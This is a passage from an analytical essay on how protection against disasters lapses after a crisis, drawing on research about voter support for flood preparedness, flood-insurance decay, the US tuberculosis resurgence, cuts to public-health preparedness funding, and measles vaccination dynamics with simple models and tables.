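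In the same study, people who said that a disaster had affected them in the past ten years divided the money much like everyone else, and so did people in counties with high recorded damage. If effort followed visible threat, both groups should have given more to preparedness. Patience was a better predictor, with the most patient respondents giving about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient.

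Information about the benefits of preparation raised support for it a little. Respondents who read that more preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave preparedness about $5 million more than those who read nothing, who gave $44 million on average. Another question proposed a local dam that would prevent $20 million in flood damage. On a scale from 10 to 100, average support was about 63 when the dam cost $14 million and 68 when it cost $2 million. Since a sevenfold difference in price changed support so little, better estimates of the return on prevention probably won't change it much either.

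In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. On average, people who had learned what their state spent thought it should spend about six times as much on each. But state legislators believed their constituents cared more about relief, and according to the 2035 Initiative, legislators remained more willing to spend on it.

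The most direct challenge to Healy and Malhotra is *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), which reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults. When asked whether prevention or relief should come first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Even among Republicans and people who distrust the government, majorities chose prevention. The survey's wording doesn't seem to have given respondents the idea of prevention, because before it had mentioned either concept, 30% brought up prevention in their own words and 33% brought up relief.

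Respondents also rated imaginary governors running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief, and others had declined to. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It also raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

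Survey answers have no direct consequences, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 state referendums from 1990 to 2022 that legislatures had placed on general election ballots and that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved 82% of these, compared with 75% of all referendums of that type. With only 11 cases, one more defeat would have lowered the figure to 73%. Some of the votes also came soon after a disaster, when supporters could expect to do well.

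When the survey was repeated in 2023, after Covid had faded from the news, support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, about twice the fall for relief. Gilens and colleagues stress how little had changed, and most respondents still put prevention first. But the drop is some evidence for the pessimists' view, because support was already slipping two years later even though Covid had killed over a million Americans.

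### Squaring the votes with the surveys

Both sets of results can be right if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Every respondent in the governor experiment knew what the governor had spent, because the question included the amount. Few voters in Healy and Malhotra's counties could have known how much the government had spent on flood control nearby, though people who got relief checks certainly knew about them.

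Officials may then make the problem worse by misreading voters' silence about prevention. A legislator who believes that voters care only about disaster relief has little reason to publicize prevention, so voters don't hear about it and don't reward it, which seems to confirm the belief. The legislator may take floods very seriously and be mistaken only about the voters, so this isn't complacency in the sense used here.

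The strength of people's preferences could also be part of the explanation. A family whose house has flooded may call its representative every week until the money comes, while a survey respondent who prefers prevention may never think about it again. The surveys can't show how much that preference weighs against taxes, abortion or the price of gas in a real election.

A good test would compare counties where officials advertised their preparedness work with counties that received the same money without publicity. Project Impact, a program the Federal Emergency Management Agency ran in the late 1990s, comes close. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and deliberately involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the White House, did 1.9% better in these counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive,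 since the chosen counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration canceled the program in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area. People there later credited Project Impact with limiting the damage.

None of this work covers upkeep. The surveys were about spending more, on a new dam or a bigger prevention budget, and the referendums that Gilens and colleagues describe mostly paid for construction and equipment. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short, a co-author of the study, advises officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, the project is bipartisan, and they explain that it will prevent catastrophic losses and suffering. A governor can probably meet those conditions for a new flood barrier, but it is harder to imagine meeting them for an air-filter replacement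 contract in its fifteenth year, in a city where people have forgotten the last epidemic.

### How long a flood stays in mind

Flood insurance gives a rare year-by-year record of how long people keep protecting themselves. Like upkeep, it lapses unless somebody pays for it again every year, although it doesn't keep water out. The US government sets the price, and a flood doesn't change it, so if more people buy insurance after a flood, their beliefs about the risk have probably changed.

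*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) found that communities hit by a flood held about 9% more flood insurance policies per person in the year after it than in the year before. The increase then shrank steadily, and after nine years it was no longer detectable. The same rise and fall followed when a community flooded again. Coverage is also low to begin with. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties in the United States have no flood insurance.

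The jump is odd because a new flood adds very little information about the risk. Most communities have decades of flood records, and public maps show which properties are at risk. Someone who used all of this information would hardly change their estimate of the risk after one more flood. Gallagher found that the data fit much better if people give old floods less weight than recent ones, or don't know about them.

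If residents forget, they need reminders, but if the people who remember move away, the newcomers need to be told. Gallagher's evidence is mixed on which of these happened. Insurance fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed up much longer in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers drove the decline. But it declined no faster in counties where many people moved in each year. On average, new arrivals made up 5.5% of a county's population each year. At that rate, if everyone were equally likely to leave, turnover alone would replace half the residents within about 12 years.

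Insurance take-up also rose in communities that had stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded one, by about a third as much as in the flooded community. The increase was just as large far from the flood as near it, and it did not depend on whether a community had historically flooded in the same years as the flooded county. People seem to have reacted to seeing a flood on the news, whether or not it was evidence about their own risk.

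This seems to contradict Bechtel and Mannino, who found that disasters leave opinions about public spending unchanged. Timing may explain part of the difference. Their question covered the previous ten years, and Gallagher's estimate implies that most of the effect of a flood eight years ago would have worn off. People may also respond to a flood by protecting their own house without changing their mind about the national budget.

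Public works can lose momentum in the same way. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a major upgrade of the city's levees, which it planned to finish in 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of the city's residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The polls asked slightly different questions, and some repairs had been made by then, but the drop is still steep for a city that had flooded three years earlier.

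### A model of flood memory

Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, turned this pattern into a mathematical model of an imaginary settlement called WetTown. Its central variable is M, the town's awareness of flood risk, which follows the equation

dM/dt = S − μM.

S is the shock of a flood and is zero at all other times. Worse damage causes a larger shock, but the shock is half as large if the town responds by raising its levees, because people then feel safer. The second term is forgetting, which halves awareness in about 14 years with μ set at 0.05 per year.

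People move away from the river after a flood and drift back as the memory fades, because trade is better near the water. The town raises its levees only after a flood, and only if the damage exceeded the cost of the work and the town can afford it. Between floods the levees decay, losing about half their height in 200 years. The levees also raise flood levels, because they keep the river from spreading out.

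In simulations covering 2,000 years, a town that couldn't afford levees flooded at every high water, but it stayed at a distance from the river and lost relatively little each time. A town with cheap levees avoided most floods, forgot about them, moved closer, and suffered rare catastrophes. Geographers call this the *levee effect*. When the levees lost half their height to decay in 200 years, the town with cheap levees grew the least of all. It grew the most when they lost only about 5%, though its rare floods were still severe.

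Occhiobello, on the river Po in Italy, has a similar history. Its population grew as the levees rose, until a levee failed in 1951 and many people left. The authorities built higher levees, and the population began to grow again.

### Thirty years between floods

The same idea can be applied to a budget. Suppose that a disaster frightens a government into spending three times what its defense needs, and that spending then halves every five years. After t years, as a multiple of the need, spending is

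3 × (1/2)^(t/5).

This falls below 1 after 5 × log₂ 3 years, or about eight. If the threat returns every 30 years, the defense is below strength for 22 of them, and on the day the threat arrives the government is spending about 5% of what it should. The result depends heavily on how fast spending fades:

| Spending halves every | Falls below need after | Share of 30 years below need | Spending when the threat returns (need = 1) |
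|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7.9 years | 74% | 0.05 |
| 10 years | 15.8 years | 47% | 0.38 |
| 15 years | 23.8 years | 21% | 0.75 |
| 20 years | 31.7 years | none | 1.06 |

Gallagher's homeowners, who were back to normal after about nine years, are closer to the top of the table than to the bottom.

A bigger initial burst of spending helps surprisingly little, because doubling it adds only one halving period of full protection. A government in the first row that started at six times the need would be covered for 13 years, and it would have to start at 64 times to be covered for the full 30. The original spending adds up to about 21 years' worth of full protection over the 30 years, but the country gets only eight years of it because so much of the money comes early. A protected fund that saved the early excess could extend the cover to about 20 years.

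If the threat instead returned every five years, spending would still be 1.5 times the need when it came, and the defense would never lapse. Small, regular attacks can therefore keep a defense in good order, but if the defense works so well that people stop noticing the attacks, they lose the reminder to maintain it. Frequent floods give cities such reminders. Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2015) note in *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology* that early warning systems and changes in land use often follow a flood.

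The example assumes that protection depends on this year's spending. That is about right for wastewater sampling but much too pessimistic for a levee, which can stand for decades after funding ends. The example also treats any shortfall as a complete lapse and assumes that the threat arrives on a fixed schedule. If the threat came at random, with a 1-in-30 chance each year, the defense would be below strength about 76% of the times it arrived. That share would be higher for an attacker who knew the budget and could choose when to strike.

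Di Baldassarre and colleagues call their model an educated hypothesis, not a prediction of what any particular town will do. They point out that it treats a town as a single person, when some residents can't afford to move and others stay because they gain most from the river. Its treatment of forgetting is probably too simple as well. *Improving Representation of Collective Memory in Socio-hydrological Models*, which surveyed 683 people on the Ningxia floodplain in China, found that the memory of floods fades through two channels, conversation and physical records. If records fade more slowly than conversation, a town could lose most of its awareness within a few years and keep the rest for generations.

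The model's omission of routine maintenance matters more for a hardened world. Its levees improve only after a flood, so it assumes that nobody will do the work without a fresh scare, which is what the pessimists need to show. If the law required engineers to inspect the levees every spring, a town would behave quite differently, even if its residents remembered little about past floods.

WetTown also learns only from its own disasters, whereas Gallagher's homeowners reacted to floods they had seen on television. Californians did the same in 2006, when 64% of them voted for $4.1 billion of flood control after watching Katrina flood New Orleans, 2,000 miles away. In Los Angeles County, 67% voted for it, although most of the money was for levees in the Central Valley. Disasters in badly defended places will remind people elsewhere to keep paying for defense, but there will be fewer of these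 reminders as defenses improve worldwide.

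## Public-health preparedness after past epidemics

Governments let public-health protection lapse much as households let flood insurance lapse, and there are counts of the people who fell ill afterwards. *Preparedness* means the staff, stocks, plans and surveillance that a government pays for before an emergency. Spending on it tends to jump in a crisis and fall afterwards, a pattern the World Bank described in 2017 as "panic and neglect". Think Global Health, which quotes the phrase, reports that pandemic preparedness received less than 1% of international health aid between 1990 and 2021.

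A budget cut after a scare doesn't prove that people became complacent or were less protected. Tuberculosis in the United States is a good case for examining both, because the government stopped paying for control, the disease came back, and cases fell again when funding returned.

### The end of federal money for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis (TB) is a bacterial disease that spreads through the air. Most people who catch it carry the bacteria for years without symptoms, and about one in ten eventually becomes ill. Antibiotics cure it, but treatment takes months, and patients usually feel well long before it ends. If they stop early, they may fall ill again and infect others, sometimes with bacteria that the drugs no longer kill. Much of a TB program's work is therefore making sure patients finish treatment and tracing their contacts.

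A country that has eliminated malaria can sometimes relax its mosquito control, but TB control can't stop after a few years of low case numbers, because the bacteria survive in people who feel healthy. GHTC, a coalition that campaigns for global health research, cites an official estimate of up to 13 million such people in the United States.

The rate of new tuberculosis (TB) cases in the United States fell by an average of 5.8% a year from 1953 to 1984, as Navin, McNabb and Crawford (2002) report in *The Continued Threat of Tuberculosis*. Federal grants to state TB programs began in 1961 and exceeded $20 million in 1969, but the government phased them out between 1970 and 1972. States instead received block grants, which they could spend on TB if they considered it a priority. By the late 1970s they were spending little of this money on TB.

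TB cases kept falling for years, but more slowly. The National Academies' *Mobilizing for Elimination* puts the yearly decline at 8.2% in 1969, 5.1% in 1980 and 3.2% in 1982. The slowdown was hard to see before about 1980, because 1969 may simply have been a good year and 5.1% isn't far below the long-run average. After that it was clear. A House committee wrote in 1982 that the decline had leveled off and that the country had recorded 27,412 new cases the year before. Congress had authorized $9 million in new TB grants for that year but provided only $1 million. By 1991 the amount provided had reached $9.1 million, which after inflation was about an eighth of what the government had spent in 1969.

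*Mobilizing for Elimination* blames policy makers who "grew complacent" as cases fell, and adds that the voluntary groups that had campaigned for TB funding turned to other causes. This explanation is probably right about the states, but less clearly right about the original federal decision. The government ended its TB grants because it was consolidating its health grants to states generally, and a federal official could have favored that policy while worrying a great deal about TB.

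The lung specialist Lee Reichman called this pattern "the U-shaped curve of concern": a program succeeds, its funding goes elsewhere, and the disease returns. Reichman (1991), in an editorial titled *The U-shaped Curve of Concern*, traced the phrase to a conference paper he had given in 1972, more than a decade before TB returned.

### New York loses its patients

Nationally, the CDC, the federal public-health agency, counted 22,201 cases in 1985 and 26,673 in 1992, a rise of 20%. If cases had kept falling at the old rate, there would have been about 14,600 in 1992.

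New York City fared much worse. *Control of tuberculosis in large cities in developed countries* (Caylà and Orcau, 2011) reports that the city's TB cases nearly tripled between 1978 and 1992, when they peaked at 3,811. Reichman reports that the city's annual spending on TB fell from $40 million in 1968–73 to about $24 million in 1978. Consumer prices rose by some 68% between 1970 and 1978, so the real cut was nearly two-thirds. The city was in a fiscal crisis, and in 1979 New York State ended a contract that had paid for half of the program. The program ran short mainly because the city and state were short of money, though somebody still had to decide to take so much of the cut from TB.

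*Resurgent tuberculosis in New York City* (Brudney and Dobkin, 1991) described what was left of the city's TB program. It followed 224 consecutive TB patients admitted to a large public hospital in 1988. The hospital discharged 178 of them on treatment and lost track of 159 (89%). Within a year, 48 of those 159 were back with active TB. The hospital discharged 40 of the 48 on treatment and lost track of 35. Doctors had drugs that could cure most of these patients, but almost nobody checked that the patients took them.

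### HIV, homelessness, immigration and drug resistance

HIV is the most serious rival explanation for the epidemic. It weakens the immune system, which makes a silent TB infection much more likely to turn into disease. Half of Brudney and Dobkin's patients had HIV. *Could a tuberculosis epidemic occur in London* (Hayward and Coker, 2000) reports that, early in the epidemic, at least 38% of patients with laboratory-confirmed TB across the city had it. HIV must have made the epidemic larger, but the national decline in TB was already stalling around 1980, too early for AIDS to have contributed much.

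The epidemic ended after New York greatly expanded *directly observed therapy*, in which health workers watch patients swallow their pills. From 1992 the number of patients in the scheme rose from under 100 to nearly 1,300. *Tuberculosis in New York City* (1995) reports that cases fell by 21% in two years, and by more than 20% among people with HIV, among homeless people and among patients with multidrug-resistant TB. This fall came before effective drug combinations for HIV became widely available, around 1996. Fewer new HIV infections in the late 1980s may have helped, as *Tuberculosis and HIV Co-infection, California, USA, 1993–2008* suggests for California, but they are unlikely to explain so fast a fall in so many groups.

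New York also reduced TB among homeless people without ending homelessness. The city had about 86,000 homeless people in 1990, and by 1992 they may have made up a quarter of its TB cases. Crowded shelters spread the disease, and people without an address are hard to follow up. Homelessness and HIV may not be fully separate causes. In *The impact of New York City's 1975 fiscal crisis*, Freudenberg, Fahs and colleagues (2006) argue that cuts to health, safety and social services worsened TB, HIV and homicide together.

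In the early 1990s, 19% of the city's laboratory-confirmed TB patients had strains resistant to several drugs. Inadequate treatment helped create these strains, but Hayward and Coker attribute the rapid growth in cases mainly to transmission among HIV patients in hospitals. A well-funded TB program might have prevented the inadequate treatment but still failed to stop the hospital transmission, because stopping it depended on isolation rooms and ventilation.

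Immigration mattered more nationally than in New York. The CDC found that cases among people born abroad rose by 47.6% between 1986 and 1992, and that their share of all cases rose from 21.6% to 27.3%. By these figures, immigrants account for about 60% of the net increase in cases. But if cases had kept falling by 5.8% a year, as the country had reason to expect, there would have been far fewer in 1992, and nearly two-thirds of the excess over that level was among people born in the United States.

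The Institute of Medicine, quoted in the CDC's summary *Institute of Medicine (IOM) Report*, called the decay of public-health services "without question the major reason" for TB's resurgence. That is a little too confident. New York's recovery shows that a good program could control TB despite widespread HIV and homelessness, but not that a bad program would have led to an epidemic without them. Most likely, the neglected program could barely control TB, and HIV then caused more cases than it could handle.

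### What it cost to regain control

The city recognized the need for action in 1987 but had no clear plan until 1992, partly because it did not routinely record drug resistance, HIV status or whether patients finished treatment. By 1995 the epidemic had cost more than $1 billion.

That figure alone doesn't prove that the cuts were a false economy, though people often cite it as proof. If the city would otherwise have kept its 1970 budget in real terms, and the cuts held it at the 1978 level, they would have saved about $1.2 billion in 1992 dollars by 1991, roughly the cost of the epidemic. This is a crude estimate, and a program with fewer and fewer patients might not have needed its full 1970 budget. The stronger argument against the cuts is that thousands of people fell ill, which the calculation leaves out.

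Freudenberg and colleagues estimate a much larger net loss from the cuts. By their estimate, New York City saved $10 billion during the fiscal crisis, but controlling TB, HIV and homicide later cost over $59 billion. HIV would have hit the city hard whatever it had spent, however, so the cuts account for only part of the $59 billion.

The restored program worked for a long time. *Essential Components of a Public Health Tuberculosis Prevention, Control, and Elimination Program* (Cole, Nilsen and colleagues, 2020) reports 895 cases in New York in 2008 and 8,920 nationwide in 2019. *Mobilizing for Elimination* gives AIDS activists much of the credit for the new money, since TB patients had little political influence. Funding then fell again, and Treatment Action Group (2018), an advocacy organization, calculated that New York's inflation-adjusted TB funding per case had dropped by 56% since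 2007. National cases kept falling for years as funding declined, but by 2025 they were rising by around 7% a year, according to WashU's *The world’s deadliest disease* (2025). After 1972, too, weaker control took more than a decade to produce rising cases.

### After the anthrax letters

Weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, and five people died. Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act almost unanimously in 2002 and provided billions of dollars for emergency supplies, hospitals and health departments. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* (Sharfstein and Lurie, 2023) describes health departments where the preparedness team had a closet full of expensive new computers while other teams' budgets shrank year after year.

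The main grant to state and local health departments, Public Health Emergency Preparedness, peaked at roughly $1 billion in 2006. Watson, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017) reported in *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* that it had since fallen by 40%. They don't say whether they adjusted for inflation, but they probably did, since that would fit two other estimates. Prices rose by about 19% between 2006 and 2016, so a 40% fall after inflation would be about 29% before adjusting for it, close to the 30% cut over 18 years reported by Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli (2020) in *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States*. Vielot and Horney (2014), in *Can Merging the Roles of Public Health Preparedness and Emergency Management*, report a fall of more than 38% after inflation between 2005 and 2012.

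For other budgets, inflation makes a large difference:

| Budget | Earlier | Later | Fall in dollars | Fall after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal TB grants | $20 million (1969) | $9.1 million (1991) | 55% | 88% |
| New York City TB spending | $40 million (1970) | $24 million (1978) | 40% | 64% |
| Federal hospital preparedness | $498 million (2003) | $227 million (2018) | 54% | 67% |
| CDC preparedness and response | $1,522 million (2010) | $850 million (2020) | 44% | 53% |

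(The last column uses US consumer prices. The bottom row starts just after a flu pandemic, so it may exaggerate the long-run trend.)

At the rates of decline since 2001, preparedness spending halves every nine to fourteen years. Governments therefore seem to forget more slowly than homeowners, whose extra flood insurance disappeared within about nine years. The federal TB grants fell to zero in three years, which looks like a decision rather than gradual forgetting.

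The grant shrank even though the United States had a new scare every few years, which should have been often enough to sustain spending that fades this slowly. The lung disease SARS came in 2003, bird flu in 2005, a flu pandemic in 2009, Ebola in 2014 and Zika soon after. Congress usually responded with separate emergency money, including $1.76 billion for Ebola, and left the regular budget alone. Funding for hospital preparedness rose 8% in 2010 and then resumed its decline. Sharfstein and Lurie note that emergency money is temporary and comes with restrictions, so a health department can't easily use it to hire permanent staff or replace old computer systems. It also arrives late. In Florida, people tested for Zika waited weeks for results because the state's laboratories couldn't keep up.

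Local health departments lost more than 51,000 jobs after 2008, according to figures that Watson and colleagues cite. The main cause was the recession, which cut state and city tax revenue. In a 2011 survey, 23% of local health departments said they had reduced or eliminated their preparedness programs.

Vielot and Horney interviewed six officials in North Carolina counties that had merged the job of health preparedness coordinator with a related one, such as emergency manager. One said that after a long spell without disasters people had "gotten a little more complacent". Others described tight budgets, or a small county where one person could sensibly do both jobs. Most thought their emergency plans had improved since the merger or would in the long run. This is weak evidence, because only six people were interviewed and they were assessing their own work, but it suggests that less money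 doesn't always mean proportionately less protection.

### The masks that nobody replaced

The Strategic National Stockpile, the US government's reserve of drugs and emergency supplies, supplied about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic. The government never replaced most of them, and the stockpile had about 12 million when Covid arrived in early 2020.

Unlike many lapses in preparedness, this one could have been found by anyone with access to the warehouse records. The government knew that it had used the masks and had more than ten years to buy new ones. The 2009 virus had turned out to be milder than feared, and Sharfstein and Lurie write that the problems it exposed led to no major changes in policy. Complacency may not fully explain the failure to replace the masks, because the stockpile also had to hold treatments for anthrax, smallpox and radiation, which Congress had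 made a priority after 2001. An official who spent a limited budget on anthrax drugs was still preparing for a disaster, though not for a pandemic.

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an international comparison by preparedness researchers, ranked the United States first in the world, with 83.5 points out of 100. More than a million Americans then died of Covid. Later research, summarized by Think Global Health, found that standard measures of preparedness, such as health-care capacity, had little connection with how well countries handled Covid. Trust in government was a better predictor. Masks and laboratory staff must help in a pandemic, but a country can have them and still do badly, so it is difficult to say how many lives the missing money would have saved.

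### Cuts on purpose

In March 2025 the federal health department moved to cancel about $11.4 billion in Covid-era grants, largely for state and local health departments, on the grounds that the pandemic was over. Twenty-three states sued to keep their money. The decision was deliberate, but it does not by itself show complacency about future pandemics, because one can believe that Covid is over and still worry about the next one. However, some of the grants paid for laboratories and disease tracking, which would also be useful in another pandemic.

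The White House's pandemic office is a clearer case of deliberate policy. Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in 2022 to coordinate federal agencies. It had 15 employees in 2024 and two in 2026, according to SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). Nikki Romanik, who helped lead the office under President Biden, gives different numbers in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*: more than 20 people at its height, six when President Trump took office in January 2025, and none by the end of that June. If both accounts are right, the White House has since added a couple of people. Either way, the administration chose to let a legally required office empty out within six months. It is harder to know what the administration believed about the risk of another pandemic, and Romanik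 is not a neutral source.

Complacency within the health agencies themselves is an even less likely explanation. In July 2026 they published a plan that would need $53.3 billion from 2027 to 2029, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* explains that the plan reflects the agencies' professional judgment. Congress would still have to provide the money. The administration let its pandemic office empty, but its own health officials think the country should spend more than two and a half times as much on preparedness.

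About 62% of the money would go to the agency that develops and buys vaccines, drugs and tests. Its budget would rise from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027, and the stockpile's from $750 million to $2.1 billion. An increase this steep, requested during an Ebola outbreak in Africa and soon after a hantavirus outbreak, could easily become the next peak in the funding cycle. It also repeats the emphasis that Sharfstein and Lurie criticize, since the United States has been much better at paying for new vaccines than at paying for the people who deliver them.

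The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent group that WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018, announced its latest report in *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (May 2026). The report concludes that the world is no safer from pandemics than it was a decade ago. The Board acknowledges that new initiatives have improved some parts of preparedness, but argues that political division, ecological disruption and more travel have offset the gains, while development aid has fallen to its lowest level since 2009. It wants governments to create a permanent body to monitor pandemic risk. The Board's own mandate ends in 2026, so there could soon be nobody responsible for detecting a decline in preparedness.

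### Does each crisis leave a higher floor?

This account may be too pessimistic, because spending falls after each crisis but perhaps never back to its pre-crisis level. If so, each crisis would leave preparedness higher than before, and a series of scares would gradually produce a well-defended country.

According to the CDC, by about 2016 all or nearly all US health departments could mobilize staff for an emergency, plan with local hospitals, and distribute emergency drugs and vaccines. Watson and colleagues say that this was not true before 2001. Health departments kept these abilities through a decade in which their main preparedness grant shrank by 40%. Even after that cut, the grant, which didn't exist before 2002, was worth roughly $600 million a year.

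Some gains have lasted even better. In 2006 Congress created the agency that develops and buys emergency vaccines and drugs. During Covid, the government used purchasing powers from the same law to order several possible vaccines at once. Research that began after SARS helped scientists identify the part of the coronavirus that a vaccine should target, and fear of pandemic flu had sped up work on mRNA vaccines. This knowledge lasted without yearly funding to preserve it, although the scientists still had to be employed.

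The evidence about health departments is weaker than it looks, because being able to mobilize staff is an easy standard to meet. According to Sharfstein and Lurie, many state and local departments could not quickly set up isolation and contact tracing for Ebola in 2014, twelve years after the funding began. Departments showed the same weakness on a far larger scale during Covid.

Preparedness also depends on ordinary health services, which can decline while the emergency program improves. Watson and colleagues point out that health departments fight outbreaks with the same clinicians who treat TB and sexually transmitted infections. In Miami, staff who normally worked on reproductive health went door to door looking for Zika infections. Many departments have since cut back or closed clinics that provide these services. A department could therefore have fewer people able to use its emergency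 equipment than in 2001, even if it has more equipment.

A crisis can also leave public-health preparedness weaker than it was before. During Covid, legislatures in more than 20 states reduced the emergency powers of health departments, and many health officials resigned under attack. The Monitoring Board says that both Ebola and Covid damaged trust in government, and that the political divisions have outlasted the emergencies. Falling trust also makes vaccination harder, even against old diseases such as measles. The panic-and-neglect account doesn't explain this kind of loss, because it is based on the assumption that a disaster makes people want more protection.

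The idea of a rising floor holds up best for inventions and purchasing powers, fairly well for basic emergency planning, and much worse for staff, stocks and public trust. New inventions also help only the people they reach, and Covid vaccines took 17 months to reach low-income countries. In a later emergency, mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach the low-income countries with outbreaks.

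## When people stop taking part: vaccination and measles

A well-funded health department can still lose control of a disease if families stop vaccinating. Almost all protection against measles comes from parents' decisions to vaccinate their children, and each new generation of parents has to make that decision again.

### The vaccination game

Suppose nearly every child in a town has had the measles vaccine, and a couple is deciding whether to vaccinate their baby. The baby will probably never meet the virus. The injection will hurt, and the couple may fear worse harm. If they care only about their own child, they have a reason to skip the vaccine. But if many couples skip it, measles comes back and they no longer have that reason.

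Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, worked out where coverage settles when everybody reasons like this. Let r be the danger that people see in the vaccine divided by the danger they see in catching the disease. Let π(p) be the chance that an unvaccinated child eventually catches the disease when a share p of children are vaccinated. If catching measles counts as a cost of 1, vaccinating costs r and not vaccinating costs π(p) on average. More parents vaccinate when π(p) is above r, and fewer do when it is below, so coverage settles where

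π(p) = r.

Once coverage is high enough to stop the disease from spreading, an unvaccinated child's chance of catching it, π(p), is zero. Even a tiny relative risk from the vaccine, r, is then a reason to skip it. Voluntary coverage therefore settles below the level that stops the disease.

How far below depends on r. In the standard epidemic model, with a perfect vaccine given at birth, π(p) is 1 − 1/(R₀(1 − p)), where R₀ is the reproduction number when nobody is immune. Setting this equal to r gives

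p = 1 − 1/(R₀(1 − r)).

For a disease with an R₀ of 12, spread stops at a coverage of 91.7%. Voluntary coverage would be:

| Danger people see in the vaccine, compared with the disease | r | Voluntary coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0.01 | 91.6% |
| One tenth | 0.1 | 90.7% |
| Half | 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Four fifths | 0.8 | 58.3% |
| The same | 1 | 0% |

If parents think the vaccine is 100 times safer than measles, coverage falls short of the threshold by about a tenth of a percentage point. So the game predicts that selfish parents will narrowly fail to eliminate measles. Coverage falls far short only if many people believe the vaccine is nearly as dangerous as the disease or find it very hard to get, since r can include a lost day's pay as well as medical risk. Balabanova and Duong (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics for individual payoff game-theoretic models of vaccination*, found the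 same pattern in a more general version of the game, where coverage approaches the threshold as r falls to 0 and collapses as r nears 1.

### Why most parents vaccinate anyway

Most voluntary vaccination programs do better than Bauch's game-theory model predicts. Bauch co-wrote the main reply to that model, *The influence of social norms on the dynamics of vaccinating behaviour* (Oraby, Thampi and Bauch, 2014). It points out that European countries with voluntary vaccination have kept polio away for decades, although parents there have almost no selfish reason to vaccinate against it.

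Their explanation is social pressure. In their model, parents gain approval in proportion to the share of other parents who make the same choice. Call the share who vaccinate x, the perceived risk of the vaccine ω and the strength of the pressure δ. When there is no disease at all, coverage still rises as long as

x > ½ (1 + ω/δ).

If social pressure is twice as strong as the perceived risk, the tipping point is 75% coverage. Parents above that level vaccinate because everyone they know does, but below it the same pressure discourages vaccination. Coverage can then stay low through repeated outbreaks, as it has in some close-knit communities. A town can stay protected or unprotected depending on its recent past, like the malaria districts with two stable states.

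Oraby and colleagues tested the model on British whooping cough data from 1967 to 2010, a period that includes a vaccine scare in the 1970s. The model fitted the data much better when it included social pressure; otherwise it produced a large epidemic in the 2000s that never happened. This doesn't show that social pressure was the cause, because anything else that kept parents vaccinating, such as persistent family doctors, might fit equally well. The fitted model also suggests that scares do lasting damage. In it, coverage in 2010 was still lower than it would have been without the scare, about 30 years after the fear had faded.

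### How the United States lost its elimination status

A measles vaccine became available in 1963, and the US government first set a goal of stopping transmission in 1966. An expert panel did not declare measles eliminated until March 2000, according to *Measles Elimination Status* (Michaud, 2026), written for the health-policy organization KFF. *Elimination* means that a disease no longer spreads continuously within a region, though cases may still be imported. A country loses the status for measles if one chain of infection continues for 12 months.

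Travelers kept bringing measles in, but it rarely spread far. The country had 64 outbreaks between 2001 and 2011, and half of them involved six people or fewer.

The most serious challenge to the United States' measles elimination status before 2025 began in late 2018, when imported cases started a large outbreak in close-knit communities with low vaccination rates in and around New York City. Officials declared an emergency, required vaccination, fined parents who refused, closed some schools and kept unvaccinated children out of others. People in the affected areas received 60,000 vaccine doses within a few months, and the outbreak ended in August 2019, just before the country would have lost that status. Ending the outbreak took compulsion even though national vaccination coverage was about 95%.

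The next big outbreak began in West Texas in early 2025. According to CIDRAP's *US ‘highly likely’ to lose measles elimination status this fall, analysis warns* (2026), the epidemic started with two imported cases and spread to 45 states. Michaud found little evidence that the worst-affected states, such as Texas and South Carolina, took measures like New York's.

The United States used to average about 180 measles cases a year, according to ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026). It had 2,289 in 2025. Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026) gives the latest federal count as 6,943 cases by December 3, 2026, the most in any year since 1991, with 775 people hospitalized and 12 deaths. About 97% of the patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status.

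The share of cases that travelers brought in gives a rough measure of how well the virus spreads locally. If 40% of cases are imported, the other 60% came from earlier cases in the count, so each case caused about 0.6 others on average.

| Period | Outbreaks | Share of cases imported | Infections caused per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2011 | 64 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 2025 | 48 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 2026, to November 13 | 43 new | 4% | 0.96 |

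(The first three columns are from Michaud.) This method can never produce an estimate above 1, however fast an epidemic grows, and it doesn't count infections that the latest patients have yet to pass on. A figure of 0.96 is therefore no evidence that measles was under control in 2026.

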